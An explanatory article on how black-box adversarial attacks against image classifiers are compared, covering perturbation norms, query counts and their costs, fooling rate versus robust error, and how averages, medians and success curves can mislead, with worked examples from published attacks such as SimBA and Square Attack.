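# Measuring adversarial robustness by fooling rate, query counts and perturbation size

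## Black-box attacks and the numbers used to compare them

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture a label such as "panda" or "camera lens". It computes a score for each possible label, usually rescaled into a probability, and returns the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so that the classifier returns a wrong label, although a person would still see the original object. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) imperceptibly changed a photograph of camera equipment, and Google's commercial labelling service then ranked "weapon" and "gun" highest.

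Early work on adversarial examples concerned spam filters, according to the taxonomy of machine learning attacks published by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to build these examples for neural networks. Their method follows the gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes as each part of the image changes. Computing a gradient requires full access to the network's internals, and an attack with that access is called white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the answers, as any customer of a cloud service can.

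The difficulty of a black-box attack depends on what the model returns for each query and on the attacker's goal. A score-based attack uses the class scores or probabilities. For example, Guo and colleagues' SimBA nudges the image in a random direction and keeps the change if the probability of the correct class falls. A decision-based attack receives only the predicted label, so it gets no signal until the label changes. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong label chosen beforehand. Against ResNet-50, a widely used network, SimBA took an average of 1,665 queries for untargeted attacks and 7,899 for targeted ones.

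Guo and colleagues name three dimensions for judging a black-box attack: how often it succeeds, how many queries it takes, and how much it changes the image. The size of the change comes first because it determines what counts as a success. An attacker who could change the whole image without limit could always get a new label.

### The size of the change

Each pixel in a colour image has three channel values, for red, green and blue, commonly on a scale from 0 to 255. Subtracting the original image from the altered one gives one difference per channel value, and most papers summarise these differences with one of three norms. L0 is the number of channel values that changed. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L∞ is the largest single difference, ignoring its sign.

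If an attack adds 3 to the red value and 4 to the green value of one pixel, subtracts 12 from the blue value of a second, and adds 84 to the green value of a third, it changes four channel values, so L0 is 4. Some authors count pixels instead, which makes L0 3. L2 is √(9 + 16 + 144 + 7,056) = √7,225 = 85, and L∞ is 84. Many papers rescale channel values to run from 0 to 1, which divides L2 and L∞ by 255 but does not change L0. L2 is then 1/3 and L∞ is about 0.33.

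Whether the three-pixel change counts as small depends on the norm. It is more than ten times the common L∞ limit of 8/255, which *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) uses. Yet it is far below the L2 limit of 5 that Li, Ji and colleagues (2020) set for larger photographs in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*. The reverse happens when every channel value in a 224 × 224 photograph changes by 8. This change is exactly at the L∞ limit, but its L2 size over all 150,528 values is about 12.2, well over 5. Giulivi, Jere and colleagues (2022) observe in *Adversarial Scratches* that attacks limited in L2 or L∞ tend to alter most of the image by amounts too small to see, whereas an L0 limit confines the attack to a few pixels. L0 does not limit how much each of those pixels changes, so the result can be plainly visible.

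A raw pixel count is also hard to interpret without the image size. Experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, typically use images of 224 × 224, or 50,176 pixels. Fifty pixels are 0.1% of such an image and 400 are 0.8%. The images in CIFAR-10, a smaller standard collection, measure only 32 × 32 (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*). That is 1,024 pixels, so fifty pixels cover nearly 5% of the image.

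### What a query is and what it costs

A query is one image submitted to the classifier, which returns an answer. When researchers attack a network on their own machine, each forward pass (one run of the network on one candidate image) counts as one query. *GRAPE* (2026), a paper on a general search method that uses attacks on classifiers as a test problem, counts queries this way, up to and including the first success.

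Queries are easy to confuse with search steps, but one step can take more than one query. SimBA first tries adding a small change to the input and, if that does not help, tries subtracting it, so each step takes one or two queries, with an average between 1.4 and 1.5. In the setting of *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), producing one new candidate may take several queries, so an attack can exhaust its query budget before completing that many iterations.

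The most tangible reason to count queries is that they cost money. Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 images when Guo and colleagues attacked its service. They estimated that some rival attacks might cost up to $150 to attack one image, the price of 100,000 queries, so they ran only the cheapest rival. SimBA's average of 1,665 queries costs about $2.50 at the same rate. Li and colleagues, facing the same price, limited their test of the service to 50 images. Google Cloud's price list sets charges per image, with the first 1,000 units each month free, so an attack that uses few enough queries might cost nothing.

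Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) note in *STROKE* that each query also adds delay and that the provider may limit the rate of requests. A provider can stop an attack that needs many queries by capping the number of requests, so Guo and colleagues argue that such attacks pose less of a security risk. NIST calls reducing the number of queries the primary challenge in the black-box setting and says recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000.

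A plain query count assumes that every query costs the same. Most existing methods make that assumption, according to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), which proposes attacks for cases where some queries cost more than others. The attack with the fewest queries may not have the lowest total cost in those cases, but common comparisons still count all queries equally.

### Fooled images and failed runs

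Suppose an attack runs on a set of images with fixed limits on the perturbation size and on the number of queries per image, Q. For image i, let T_i be the number of queries the attack needs to find an altered version that stays within the size limit and gets a wrong label (or, in a targeted attack, the chosen wrong label). The fooling rate p, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of images with T_i ≤ Q.

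Normally the set contains only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, since an image it already gets wrong would count as a success without any attack. In the 2026 paper with the 8/255 limit, the classifier is right on 94.98% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so the attacks run on those 9,498 images. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, a documentation page for a robustness-testing library, separates performance under attack on all samples from performance on the samples that were correct beforehand. The robust error is the share of all test images that the classifier gets wrong under attack, including those it got wrong before. If a is the accuracy before the attack, and images already wrong stay wrong, then robust error = (1 − a) + a × p.

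The fooling rate is easy to compute. Query counts are harder to summarise, because a failed run shows only that T_i, the number of queries needed for input i, is greater than the query limit Q. T_i might be Q + 1, or there might be no successful alteration to find.

One convention computes query statistics over successful attacks only, as *Square Attack* (2019) does, which gives a successes-only average and median. The other includes every attacked image and counts each failure as the full budget of Q queries, which gives an all-images average and median. Gupta and colleagues compute their main average this way. The second convention measures how many queries the attacker used, but it still understates how many it would have taken to fool the images on which the attack failed.

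The two averages are linked by simple bookkeeping. Let N be the number of images attacked. The pN successes used pN × (successes-only average) queries between them, and the (1 − p)N failures used Q each. Adding the two totals and dividing by N gives

all-images average = p × (successes-only average) + (1 − p) × Q.

This holds only if every failed run is counted as exactly Q queries. An attack that runs out of moves early uses fewer, and one that checks the limit only between batches can use more. Limiting steps instead of queries also breaks the condition. Guo and colleagues stopped untargeted runs of SimBA after 10,000 steps, and each step takes one or two queries, so a failed run could have used anywhere from 10,000 to 20,000 queries.

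No such formula converts one median into the other, because the conversion requires the individual query counts. The all-images median depends only on the half of the images with the lowest counts, so the query count assigned to failures does not affect it as long as the attack fools more than half of the images. If the attack fools fewer than half, the median equals Q.

For example, suppose an attack is run on ten 224 × 224 images, with Q set to 1,000 and a size limit of 50 pixels. It fools eight images, after 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 100, 140 and 400 queries, and fails on two, so the fooling rate is 80%. The eight successes took 800 queries in total, which gives a successes-only average of 100 and a median of 50, midway between 40 and 60. The average is double the median because one image took 400 queries, half the total. Counting the two failures at 1,000 queries each raises the total to 2,800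 and the average to 280, which matches the formula's 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,000. The all-images median is 80, midway between 60 and 100. If the ten images came from a test set of twelve, and the classifier had misclassified the other two before the attack, the robust error is 10 out of 12, or 83%.

Now keep the attack and the images as they are, and lower only the query limit, to 100.

| Measure | Q = 1,000 | Q = 100 |
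|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | 80% | 60% |
| Successes-only average | 100 | 43 |
| Successes-only median | 50 | 35 |
| All-images average | 280 | 66 |
| All-images median | 80 | 80 |

Here, lowering the query limit Q more than halved both averages, even though the attack itself did not change. Only the all-images median stayed the same. Averages from different papers can therefore be compared only if the papers used the same Q.

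A success curve removes the need to choose a single query limit. It plots the fooling rate against the number of queries allowed, so it is the cumulative distribution of the T_i up to Q. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) presents its results this way. For the ten images, the curve is at 40% after 50 queries, 60% after 100 and 80% after 400, and then stays flat. A fooled image adds to the area under the curve from query T_i onwards, a width of Q − T_i, and a failure adds nothing, so the area is Q minus the all-images average, here 1,000 − 280 = 720.

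Li and colleagues report both averages and the area for the same runs, with Q at 2,000, so the formula can be checked on real data. Their attack, PPBA, fooled 84.8% of images on ResNet-50 under the L2 limit, with a successes-only average of 430. The formula predicts an all-images average of 669, and they report 668. The area should then be about 1,332, and they report 1,331.3. The results for a rival attack, the SimBA variant SimBA-DCT, show a small discrepancy that readers can find only because both averages are reported. The formula gives 785, while the table lists 779. The gap would close if SimBA-DCT's failed runs were counted as about 1,950 queries on average instead of 2,000.

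The choice between averaging queries over successful attacks only and over all images can also reverse a ranking. In Li and colleagues' L∞ test on ResNet-50, the rival attack Bandits has the lower successes-only average, with 409 queries against 427 for PPBA. Over all images, Bandits averages 648 queries and PPBA 481, because Bandits fooled 84.9% of the images and PPBA 96.6%. Harder images tend to take more queries, and a successes-only average leaves out the images an attack fails on. Li and colleagues consider the successes-only average more useful, but warn that it gives a false impression of attacks with low success rates, and they report the all-images average as a supplement.

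*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) provides a much starker example. It introduces an attack called SWITCH, which uses gradients from a substitute network and reverses direction when a step does not help. For comparison, it also tests a version that never reverses. With Q at 10,000, this simpler version fooled only 25.6% of images on one network. Over those successes it averaged 399 queries with a median of 35, the lowest median of the nine attacks in the table. Full SWITCH fooled 98.6% of images with a median of 54. When the supplement repeats the calculation over all images, the simpler version averages 7,542 queries with a median of 10,000, and ranks last on both measures, while full SWITCH has a median of 56. Counting queries only for successes can make an attack look very fast when it fools only the easy images.

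### Three quantities that trade off

Including failed attacks in the query count accounts for the link between queries and fooling rate, but not for perturbation size. Guo and colleagues point out that an attack can artificially lower its query count by succeeding less often or by making larger changes.

In SimBA, each accepted nudge has a fixed length and is at right angles to the others, so after T of them the L2 size of the change is at most the nudge length times the square root of T. With the length of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 400 accepted nudges produce an L2 size of at most 4. Nudges of 0.4 reach the same bound after 100. An experimenter with few queries can use longer nudges to change the image more with each one, but the total change will be larger if the number of nudges does not fall enough to compensate. Raising the size limit also helps an attack, since every alteration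 allowed under the old limit is still allowed and others become available.

Even careful reporting may leave no clear winner between two attacks. In the targeted test on ResNet-50, SimBA fooled the model on every image, with an average of 7,899 queries and an average L2 perturbation of 9.53. SimBA-DCT, which changes the image along smooth, low-frequency patterns instead of one channel value at a time, fooled it on 96.5% of images, with averages of 8,824 queries and 7.04. SimBA therefore leads on fooling rate and average queries, and SimBA-DCT on perturbation size. But SimBA-DCT has the lower median query count, 4,854 compared with 7,038, so the ranking depends on which figure is used. A query count can rank two attacks only when their fooling rates and perturbation sizes are equal, or at least reported alongside it.

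## What counts as a fooled image: a 2021 review of published success rates

A fooling rate depends on what the experimenter counts as a success, and published papers use different criteria. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, collected the results of 20 black-box attacks published since 2019 and identified which ones are comparable. Seven of the attacks are score-based, seven are decision-based, and three are transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds an altered image on a substitute network and submits it to the real target. The other three work outside the usual L2 and L∞ limits, for example by recolouring the picture or pasting a textured patch over part of it.

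### Three conditions for success

Mahmood and Rathbun describe each paper's rule for counting an image as fooled with three switches, [w_c, w_q, w_ε], each set to 1 or 0. If w_c is 1, the altered image must get a wrong label (in a targeted attack, the chosen one). If w_q is 1, the attack must finish within a fixed query limit. If w_ε is 1, the change must stay within a size limit, ε. A 0 means the paper did not use that condition. The success rate is the share of images the classifier originally labeled correctly that meet every condition in use. In the formula, w_ε multiplies the size of the change, so setting it to 0 reduces the requirement to 0 ≤ ε, which always holds. The query switch works the same way.

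A fooling rate with both limits in place is written as [1, 1, 1]. Mahmood and Rathbun marked only two of the 20 papers as using that rule.

| [w_c, w_q, w_ε] | Papers | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | 2 | QEBA, SurFree |
| [1, 0, 1] | 9 | Square Attack, PPBA, P-RGF, TREMBA, ZO-NGD, RayS, Adaptive, DaST, PO-TI |
| [1, 0, 0] | 6 | ZO-ADMM, qMeta, NonLinear-BA, CornerSearch, ColorFool, Patch |
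| [1, 1, 0] | 1 | HSJA |
| [0, 1, 0] | 2 | qFool, GeoDA |

The bottom row looks odd because an attack that doesn't have to produce a wrong label can hardly fail. The papers on qFool and GeoDA fix the number of queries and report the median size of the change. Mahmood and Rathbun object that readers cannot work out from a median size what share of the altered images the classifier got wrong.

The survey's main example compares two attacks on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. It quotes success rates of 92.2% for Square Attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced ZO-ADMM. The survey marks Square Attack [1, 0, 1] and ZO-ADMM [1, 0, 0], which would mean that only Square Attack had to respect a size limit. If that were so, the two rates couldn't show which attack is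 stronger, because an attack with no size limit could replace the photograph with a different one.

The principle is right, but the original papers give different conditions from the ones in the survey.

| | Square Attack | ZO-ADMM |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the survey's example | 92.2% | 100% |
| Rate in the attack's own paper | 92.9% | 98% with scores, 100% with labels only |
| Size limit | L2 of 5 | L∞ of 0.05 |
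| Query limit | 10,000 | none stated |
| Images | 1,000 | 100 |

The 100% success rate is for the decision-based version of ZO-ADMM, which starts from an image that already has the wrong label and gradually moves it towards the original. The score-based version, the natural comparison for Square Attack, reached 98%, the figure in the survey's own results table. Zhao and colleagues also limited the perturbation size to an L∞ of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, and Square Attack did have a query limit. On this reading, the marks should be [1, 1, 1] for Square Attack and [1, 0, 1] for ZO-ADMM. PPBA also looks miscategorized, since Li and colleagues stopped it at 2,000 queries.

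Even with the marks corrected, the two rates are not comparable, because the size limits use different norms. Inception v3 takes images of 299 × 299, so changing every channel value by 0.05 gives an L2 size of about 26, five times what Square Attack was allowed. In *Square Attack*, the same attack on the same network failed on 7.1% of images under the L2 limit but on only 0.3% under an L∞ limit of 0.05. With the L∞ figure, Square Attack leads by 99.7% to 98%, reversing the order in the survey's example. The query limits and the images still differ, so even that is not a clean ranking.

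The three switches therefore work best as a first filter. Two rates are comparable only if their settings match, and even then they may not be comparable unless the norm, the limits and the network also match. The results table in *Back in Black* similarly mixes two kinds of average in its column of average queries. For ResNet-50 under an L2 limit of 5, it lists 668 for PPBA, averaged over all images, and 616 for Square Attack, averaged over successes only. PPBA's successes-only average was 430, though with a query limit one-fifth the size.

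The notation also doesn't specify what the attacker knows. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 164 attacks. ODS-RGF, an attack that uses substitute networks to choose its search directions, needed 1,242 queries on average when its inventors compared it with Square Attack, which used no substitutes and needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then let Square Attack use the same four substitute networks. They first built altered images on the substitutes, and ran Square Attack only where those images failed to fool the target. Its average fell to 117 queries, with a fooling rate of 100%, against 97.7% for ODS-RGF. Most of ODS-RGF's apparent advantage had come from the extra networks.

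### Changed labels and wrong labels

All of these rates count errors against the true label. The term "fooling rate" goes back at least to *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), where it instead means the share of images whose predicted label changes. A universal perturbation is a single fixed change added to every image. The researchers computed one for each of several networks from 10,000 training images and tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With an L∞ limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, the predicted label changed for 93.7% of images on the VGG-F network and 77.8% on VGG-19.

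Their rate is the probability that k(x + v) ≠ k(x), where k(x) is the label the classifier gives to image x and v is the perturbation. This definition does not use the true label. That suits their question of how stable the classifier's answers are, but it leads to odd cases. Suppose the classifier labels a cat as a dog. The image counts as fooled if the perturbation changes the label to cat, but not if the label stays dog, even though that label is wrong.

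Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly. A perturbation changes the labels of 40 of those 80 and 15 of the other 20, and three of the 15 become correct. The same predictions give three different figures. The share of changed labels is 55%. The fooling rate on images that were correct beforehand is 40 out of 80, or 50%. The robust error is 57%, which counts the 40 new errors and the 17 old ones that remain.

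The first two measures agree if the test set contains only images that the classifier initially labels correctly, because any change of label is then a new error. Suya and colleagues note that the black-box attacks they surveyed implicitly work this way, and also rely on the assumption that the alteration leaves the true label unchanged. Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on 1,000 images that were initially classified correctly, to avoid "artificially inflating the success rate".

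Choosing those images takes care, as a bug in the code for the rival attack Bandits shows. Networks of this kind expect standardised input, meaning channel values shifted and rescaled as they were in training. The Bandits code skipped that step when it checked which images the network classified correctly, so it selected the wrong set. With the bug fixed, *Square Attack* reports a failure rate of 2.0% for Bandits on the network VGG-16-BN under the L∞ limit, compared with 8.4% in the original paper. Under the L2 limit, the rate fell from 17.2% to 10.2%. The bug had made the attack look worse, probably because a network given badly scaled images classifies only the easy ones correctly, and those are harder to attack.

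### From fooling rate to robust error

Leaving out the images that were wrong beforehand makes sense for judging an attack. For someone who has to rely on the classifier, those images are errors like any other, so robust error includes them. An equivalent form of the formula given earlier is

robust error = 1 − clean accuracy × (1 − fooling rate),

where clean accuracy is the accuracy before the attack. *Square Attack* uses both kinds of measure, giving failure rates for ordinary ImageNet networks and robust accuracy, which is 1 minus robust error, for networks trained to resist attack.

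Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) report both measures for the same runs in *Sparse-RS*. One of the attacks they tested was ADMM, the method of Zhao and colleagues, set to alter as few pixels as possible. With at most 50 altered pixels and 10,000 queries per image, its robust error on a ResNet-50 was 29.0% and its fooling rate was 8.8%, so reading the robust error as a fooling rate would overstate the attack's success more than threefold.

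Under the formula, the two figures imply a clean accuracy of (1 − 0.290) / (1 − 0.088) = 0.710 / 0.912, or about 78%. The figures for Sparse-RS's own attack, 95.8% and 94.6%, imply the same accuracy. The test used 500 images, so the network got about 389 right and 111 wrong before the attack. ADMM added about 34 errors, so roughly three quarters of the robust error came from images the network already got wrong.

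Mixing up the two measures can produce a false tie. In the same test, a competing attack called JSMA-CE had a fooling rate of 29.0%, the same number as ADMM's robust error, but JSMA-CE's robust error was 44.8%. JSMA-CE is clearly the better attack on either measure, leading by 20 points in fooling rate and 16 in robust error. For two attacks on one network, the gap in robust error always equals the gap in fooling rate multiplied by the network's clean accuracy.

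Fooling rate and robust error can rank two networks differently when their clean accuracies differ. Suppose one network has 95% clean accuracy and a fooling rate of 50%, and another has 78% and 40%. The second has a lower fooling rate but a higher robust error, 53.2% against 52.5%. If a paper reports clean accuracy, readers can calculate either measure from the other.

ADMM's results also illustrate Mahmood and Rathbun's point about conditions better than their own example does. This score-based method fooled 98% of images when it could change every pixel slightly, but 8.8% when it could change only 50 pixels. The networks also differed, but that is unlikely to explain much of such a large gap.

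### How much a small lead means

A fooling rate is an estimate from a sample of images, so another sample would give a slightly different number. If the images are a random sample of n and the rate is p, the standard error, or typical size of that variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 90% on 500 images, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or about 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 87% to 93%.

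Removing images that were misclassified before the attack makes the sample smaller. If 389 of 500 images remain, the standard error of a 90% success rate rises to 1.5 points. Zhao and colleagues' 98% on 100 images has a standard error of 1.4 points, so Square Attack's lead of 1.7 points under the same L∞ limit could well be chance. The standard error formula breaks down at a success rate of 100%, where it gives zero. An attack that fails on 3% of all images would still fool every image in a sample of 100 about one time in twenty.

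If two attacks run on separate samples of 500 images and each fools about 90% of them, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points. A lead of less than about four points is then weak evidence that one attack is better. Many papers run all their attacks on the same images, which reduces this error by an amount that depends on the overlap between the images each attack fools.

To compare two attacks, a reader needs to know their success rates and how many images each attack fooled that the other did not. Suppose attack A fools 460 of 500 images and attack B fools 450. If A fools every image that B does and ten more, its lead is convincing, since the ten images on which the attacks differ would all favor the same attack by chance only about once in 500 tries. If instead A alone fools 40 images and B alone fools 30, the same lead rests on 70 images, and a split at least that uneven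 would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time.

Attacks that make random choices also vary from run to run. *Square Attack* reports results from ten runs with different random seeds. On ResNet-50 under the L2 limit, the failure rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On a handwritten-digit network trained to resist L∞ attacks, robust accuracy under an L2 attack averaged 16.0% with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. These standard deviations measure variation from the random search but not from the choice of test images, so a small spread between seeds does not justify trusting a small lead of one attack over another.

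### One rate for many images and tasks

Even a precisely measured rate is an average over one particular test. Suya and colleagues object that evaluations usually report only success rates and, where relevant, query counts, and ignore how success varies across images and tasks. Their evidence is strongest for tasks. Against ordinary networks with a large perturbation limit, almost every attack they tested succeeded close to 100% of the time, so the rates could not distinguish good attacks from mediocre ones. When they halved the L∞ limit from 16/255 to 8/255, success rates could drop below 60%. Against a network trained to resist adversarial examples, the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 points. The ranking of attacks also changed between tests. SMIMI-FGSM did well in most of them, but two other attacks beat it on another network trained to resist adversarial examples.

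Those experiments used transfer attacks, which do not search by querying the target, so the exact numbers do not apply to attacks like SimBA or Square Attack. Suya and colleagues make one comparison of query-based attacks, with 10,000 queries per image. Attacks with access to every class score almost always succeed, while the best decision-based attack they considered succeeds about 20% of the time. They recommend that every evaluation include some harder tests, such as targeted attacks, small size limits and hardened networks.

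The papers contain much less evidence about variation between images. Guo and colleagues provide some in their histograms of query counts, which have long tails. In the targeted test, SimBA-DCT had still failed on a few per cent of images after 60,000 queries, about twelve times its median query count.

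## Square Attack and its rivals: when the average and the median disagree

An attack can have a lower median query count than its rival but a higher average if it needs far more queries on a few images than on the rest. The main comparison in *Square Attack* contains such a case. The comparison covers three networks trained on ImageNet (Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN), with 1,000 validation images and at most 10,000 queries per image. The perturbation size is limited to 0.05 in L∞ or 5 in L2, with channel values from 0 to 1, and all query statistics include only successful attacks.

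Square Attack is a score-based random search. It first adds thin vertical stripes to the image, then repeatedly changes a randomly placed square and keeps the change if the scores move towards a misclassification. Its L∞ rivals are Bandits, the Parsimonious attack, SignHunter and two versions of DFO ("derivative-free optimisation"). *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) introduced DFO, which samples random candidates and shifts later samples towards the best ones. The continuous version, DFO-c, can change a channel value by any amount within the limit, while the discrete version, DFO-d, changes every value by the full limit, up or down.

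Each cell gives the failure rate, the average and the median under the L∞ limit. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957, 218 | 1.4%, 727, 136 | 2.0%, 394, 36 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5%, 722, 237 | – | – |
| SignHunter | 2.0%, 579, – | – | – |
| DFO-c | 0.8%, 630, 259 | 0.0%, 270, 143 | 0.1%, 219, 107 |
| DFO-d | 2.3%, 424, 20 | 1.2%, 417, 20 | 0.5%, 211, 2 |
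| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197, 24 | 0.0%, 73, 11 | 0.0%, 31, 1 |

DFO-d's median query count is within ten of Square Attack's on every network, and on Inception v3 it is lower (20 against 24). But DFO-d's average is 2.2 times Square Attack's on Inception v3, 5.7 times on ResNet-50 and 6.8 times on VGG-16-BN, and it fails on more images on all three networks. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries widens the gap. On Inception v3, this raises DFO-d's average from 424 to 644 and Square Attack's from 197 to only 226.

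The two sets of figures come from different experiments. DFO had no official code, so the Square Attack paper uses DFO results from Meunier and colleagues, who tested on 10,000 images. The choice of images could easily explain a gap of four queries between the medians, but the gap between the averages is far too large to explain this way.

### Where the long tail comes from

The average and median together show roughly how heavy the tail of query counts is. On Inception v3, DFO-d needed 20 queries or fewer for half of the images on which it succeeded. Those images add at most 10 queries to the average of 424, so the slower half must have averaged at least 828. Square Attack's slower half averaged at most 393, since each image in its faster half took at least one query. DFO-d therefore needs more than twice as many queries as Square Attack on the slower half, although the two attacks are about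 equally fast on the faster half.

Some images are so close to being misclassified that almost any change of the permitted size is enough, while others require a long search. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a large comparison of black-box attacks, attributes most of the differences in query-based attacks' results to the original image's position on the network's loss surface, which is roughly how close the classifier is to an error before the attack starts. Every image takes at least one query, but a hard one can take thousands, so the distribution of query counts always has its tail on the right.

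Guo and colleagues also found averages well above medians in their untargeted test on ResNet-50. SimBA had a median of 944 queries and an average of 1,665, while SimBA-DCT had a median of 582 and an average of 1,283. They call the median "much more representative", yet their main table lists only averages. The two were closer on the small images of CIFAR-10, where a targeted SimBA attack fooled every image with an average of 322 queries and a median of 297.

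A limit on perturbation size can also lower the average query count by turning slow successes into failures. Square Attack tested SimBA-DCT on ResNet-50 with an L2 limit of 5 and reports an average of only 582 queries and a median of 467. The fooling rate was 87.3%, compared with 97.8% in Guo and colleagues' test, which had no such limit. The samples and some settings differ, but the limit probably explains much of the drop in the average. SimBA's total perturbation grows with every step it keeps, so the longest searches are the most likely to exceed the limit.

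One experiment in *Square Attack* shows that the median and average query counts can depend on different parts of an attack. The paper compares several versions of the attack on ResNet-50 under the L∞ limit. Every version fooled the model on every image, so failures don't complicate the comparison. When the search changed scattered values instead of squares, starting from stripes rather than random noise cut the median from 132 queries to 48, but the average barely changed, from 393 to 401. Switching from scattered values to squares, while still starting from stripes, cut the average from 401 to 153 and the median from 48 to 15.

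Square Attack's median of 1 query on VGG-16-BN is an extreme case. The initial stripes fooled the model on at least half of the images before any search began, so this median measures only the starting pattern.

Meunier and colleagues explain DFO-d's tail in a similar way. Full-size changes find easy errors quickly, but a search limited to them fails more often and uses more queries on hard cases. Their results only partly support this. In their main untargeted test, a version of DFO-d has both the lowest average and the lowest median. The expected reversal appears when they change the loss function, the number that the search tries to improve. DFO-d then has a lower median than one continuous version (37 queries against 63) but a higher average (510 against 347), and it fools slightly fewer images. The restriction does more harm in the harder targeted test, where DFO-d fools 64.2% of images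 and the matching continuous version fools 94.0%.

### The total bill and the typical image

Suppose attack A needs 20 queries on 95 of 100 images and 4,000 on the other five, while attack B needs 100 on every image.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Total queries | 21,900 | 10,000 |
| Average | 219 | 100 |
| Median | 20 | 100 |
| 90th percentile | 20 | 100 |
| 99th percentile | 4,000 | 100 |

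A has the lower median and B the lower average. Five images account for 91% of A's queries.

The average query count, multiplied by the number of images, gives the total number of queries, which determines the total cost. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the price that Guo and colleagues paid, A costs $32.85 for the hundred images and B costs $15. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* uses this kind of measure for its headline comparison, in which SignHunter uses 2.5 times fewer queries in total than the best earlier attacks combined. The median describes the typical image. Someone who wants to alter one photograph will probably pay 3 cents with A and certainly 15 cents with B.

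Neither number is much help to an attacker who can give up early. With a limit of 1,000 queries, A fails on the five hard images and its all-images average falls to 69, below B's. An attacker with both methods could do better by running A for 20 queries and then switching to B on the remaining images, which fools all 100 images with an average of 25 queries. This option is easy to see from the success curves, because A's reaches 95% at 20 queries and stays flat until 4,000, while B's goes from zero to 100% at 100 queries.

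Percentiles are points on the success curve. The 90th percentile is the number of queries within which an attack fools 90% of the images. A paper that gave the median, the 90th and the 99th percentile would show both A's speed and its tail. High percentiles need large samples, since the 99th percentile of 1,000 images depends on the slowest ten or so. They also need a high fooling rate. If an attack fools 97% of images, we know only that its 99th percentile over all images exceeds the query limit.

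The average also depends heavily on how many hard images the sample contains. If 5% of all images are hard for A, a random sample of 100 will contain two or fewer about 12% of the time. With exactly two, A's average would be 99.6, and A would beat B on both measures. Repeated runs on the same images don't measure this variation. Square Attack's L∞ average on ResNet-50 was 72 over ten runs, and the standard deviation of only 2 doesn't show how much that average would change with different images.

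### The jump at 50%

The median over all images has a different weakness. It can drop from the query limit to a small number once the attack fools more than half of the images.

Suppose an attack with a limit of 10,000 queries fools 499 of 1,000 images, each in 42 queries. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the median over all images is 10,000. If the attack fools two more images, also in 42 queries each, the median drops to 42, while the average drops only from 5,031 to 5,011.

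Croce and colleagues report a real case in the appendix to *Sparse-RS*, where they tested a black-box version of PGD0 on a VGG network with a limit of 10,000 queries. PGD0 normally needs gradients, which this version estimates from queries.

| Pixels the attack may change | Fooling rate | All-images average | All-images median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.1% | 5,563 | 10,000 |
| 150 | 68.1% | 3,447 | 42 |

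The larger pixel allowance cut the median number of queries by a factor of more than 200, but the average by only 38%. Failures account for most of both averages. With 150 pixels, the attack failed on 31.9% of images, and these contribute 3,190 of the 3,447 queries in the average.

The median of 42 still shows that half of all the images took 42 queries or fewer, but it doesn't describe the successes beyond that half. Subtracting the failures leaves 257 queries, of which the fastest half of the images contributed at most 21. The remaining successes, about 18% of all images, must therefore have averaged roughly 1,300 queries. The drop at 50% also isn't always so steep. Another attack in the same test, JSMA-CE, fooled 58.8% of images and had a median of 2,460.

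When fooling rates are near 50%, a difference between two medians taken over all images can therefore come from just a few images. The fooling rate and the average are better guides in such cases.

### Comparing attacks on the same fooled images

Statistics computed only over successes don't have this jump, but they can make an attack that fools only the easier images look more efficient than it is. In the L2 test in *Square Attack*, SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries on Inception v3 and Square Attack averaged 1,100, but SimBA-DCT fooled only 64.5% of the images, compared with 92.9% for Square Attack. Fooling additional hard images can raise the median over successes as well as the mean.

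The researchers therefore recalculated the statistics using only the images that all three L2 attacks had fooled. Each pair of numbers below is an average and a median.

| Network | Attack | Failure rate | Its own successes | Images all three fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Bandits | 9.8% | 1,486, 660 | 536, 368 |
| | SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651, 564 | 647, 552 |
| | Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100, 385 | 352, 181 |
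| ResNet-50 | Bandits | 6.8% | 939, 392 | 635, 314 |
| | SimBA-DCT | 12.7% | 582, 467 | 563, 446 |
| | Square Attack | 0.7% | 616, 170 | 287, 116 |
| VGG-16-BN | Bandits | 10.2% | 511, 196 | 398, 177 |
| | SimBA-DCT | 7.9% | 452, 360 | 421, 332 |
| | Square Attack | 0.8% | 377, 109 | 217, 80 |

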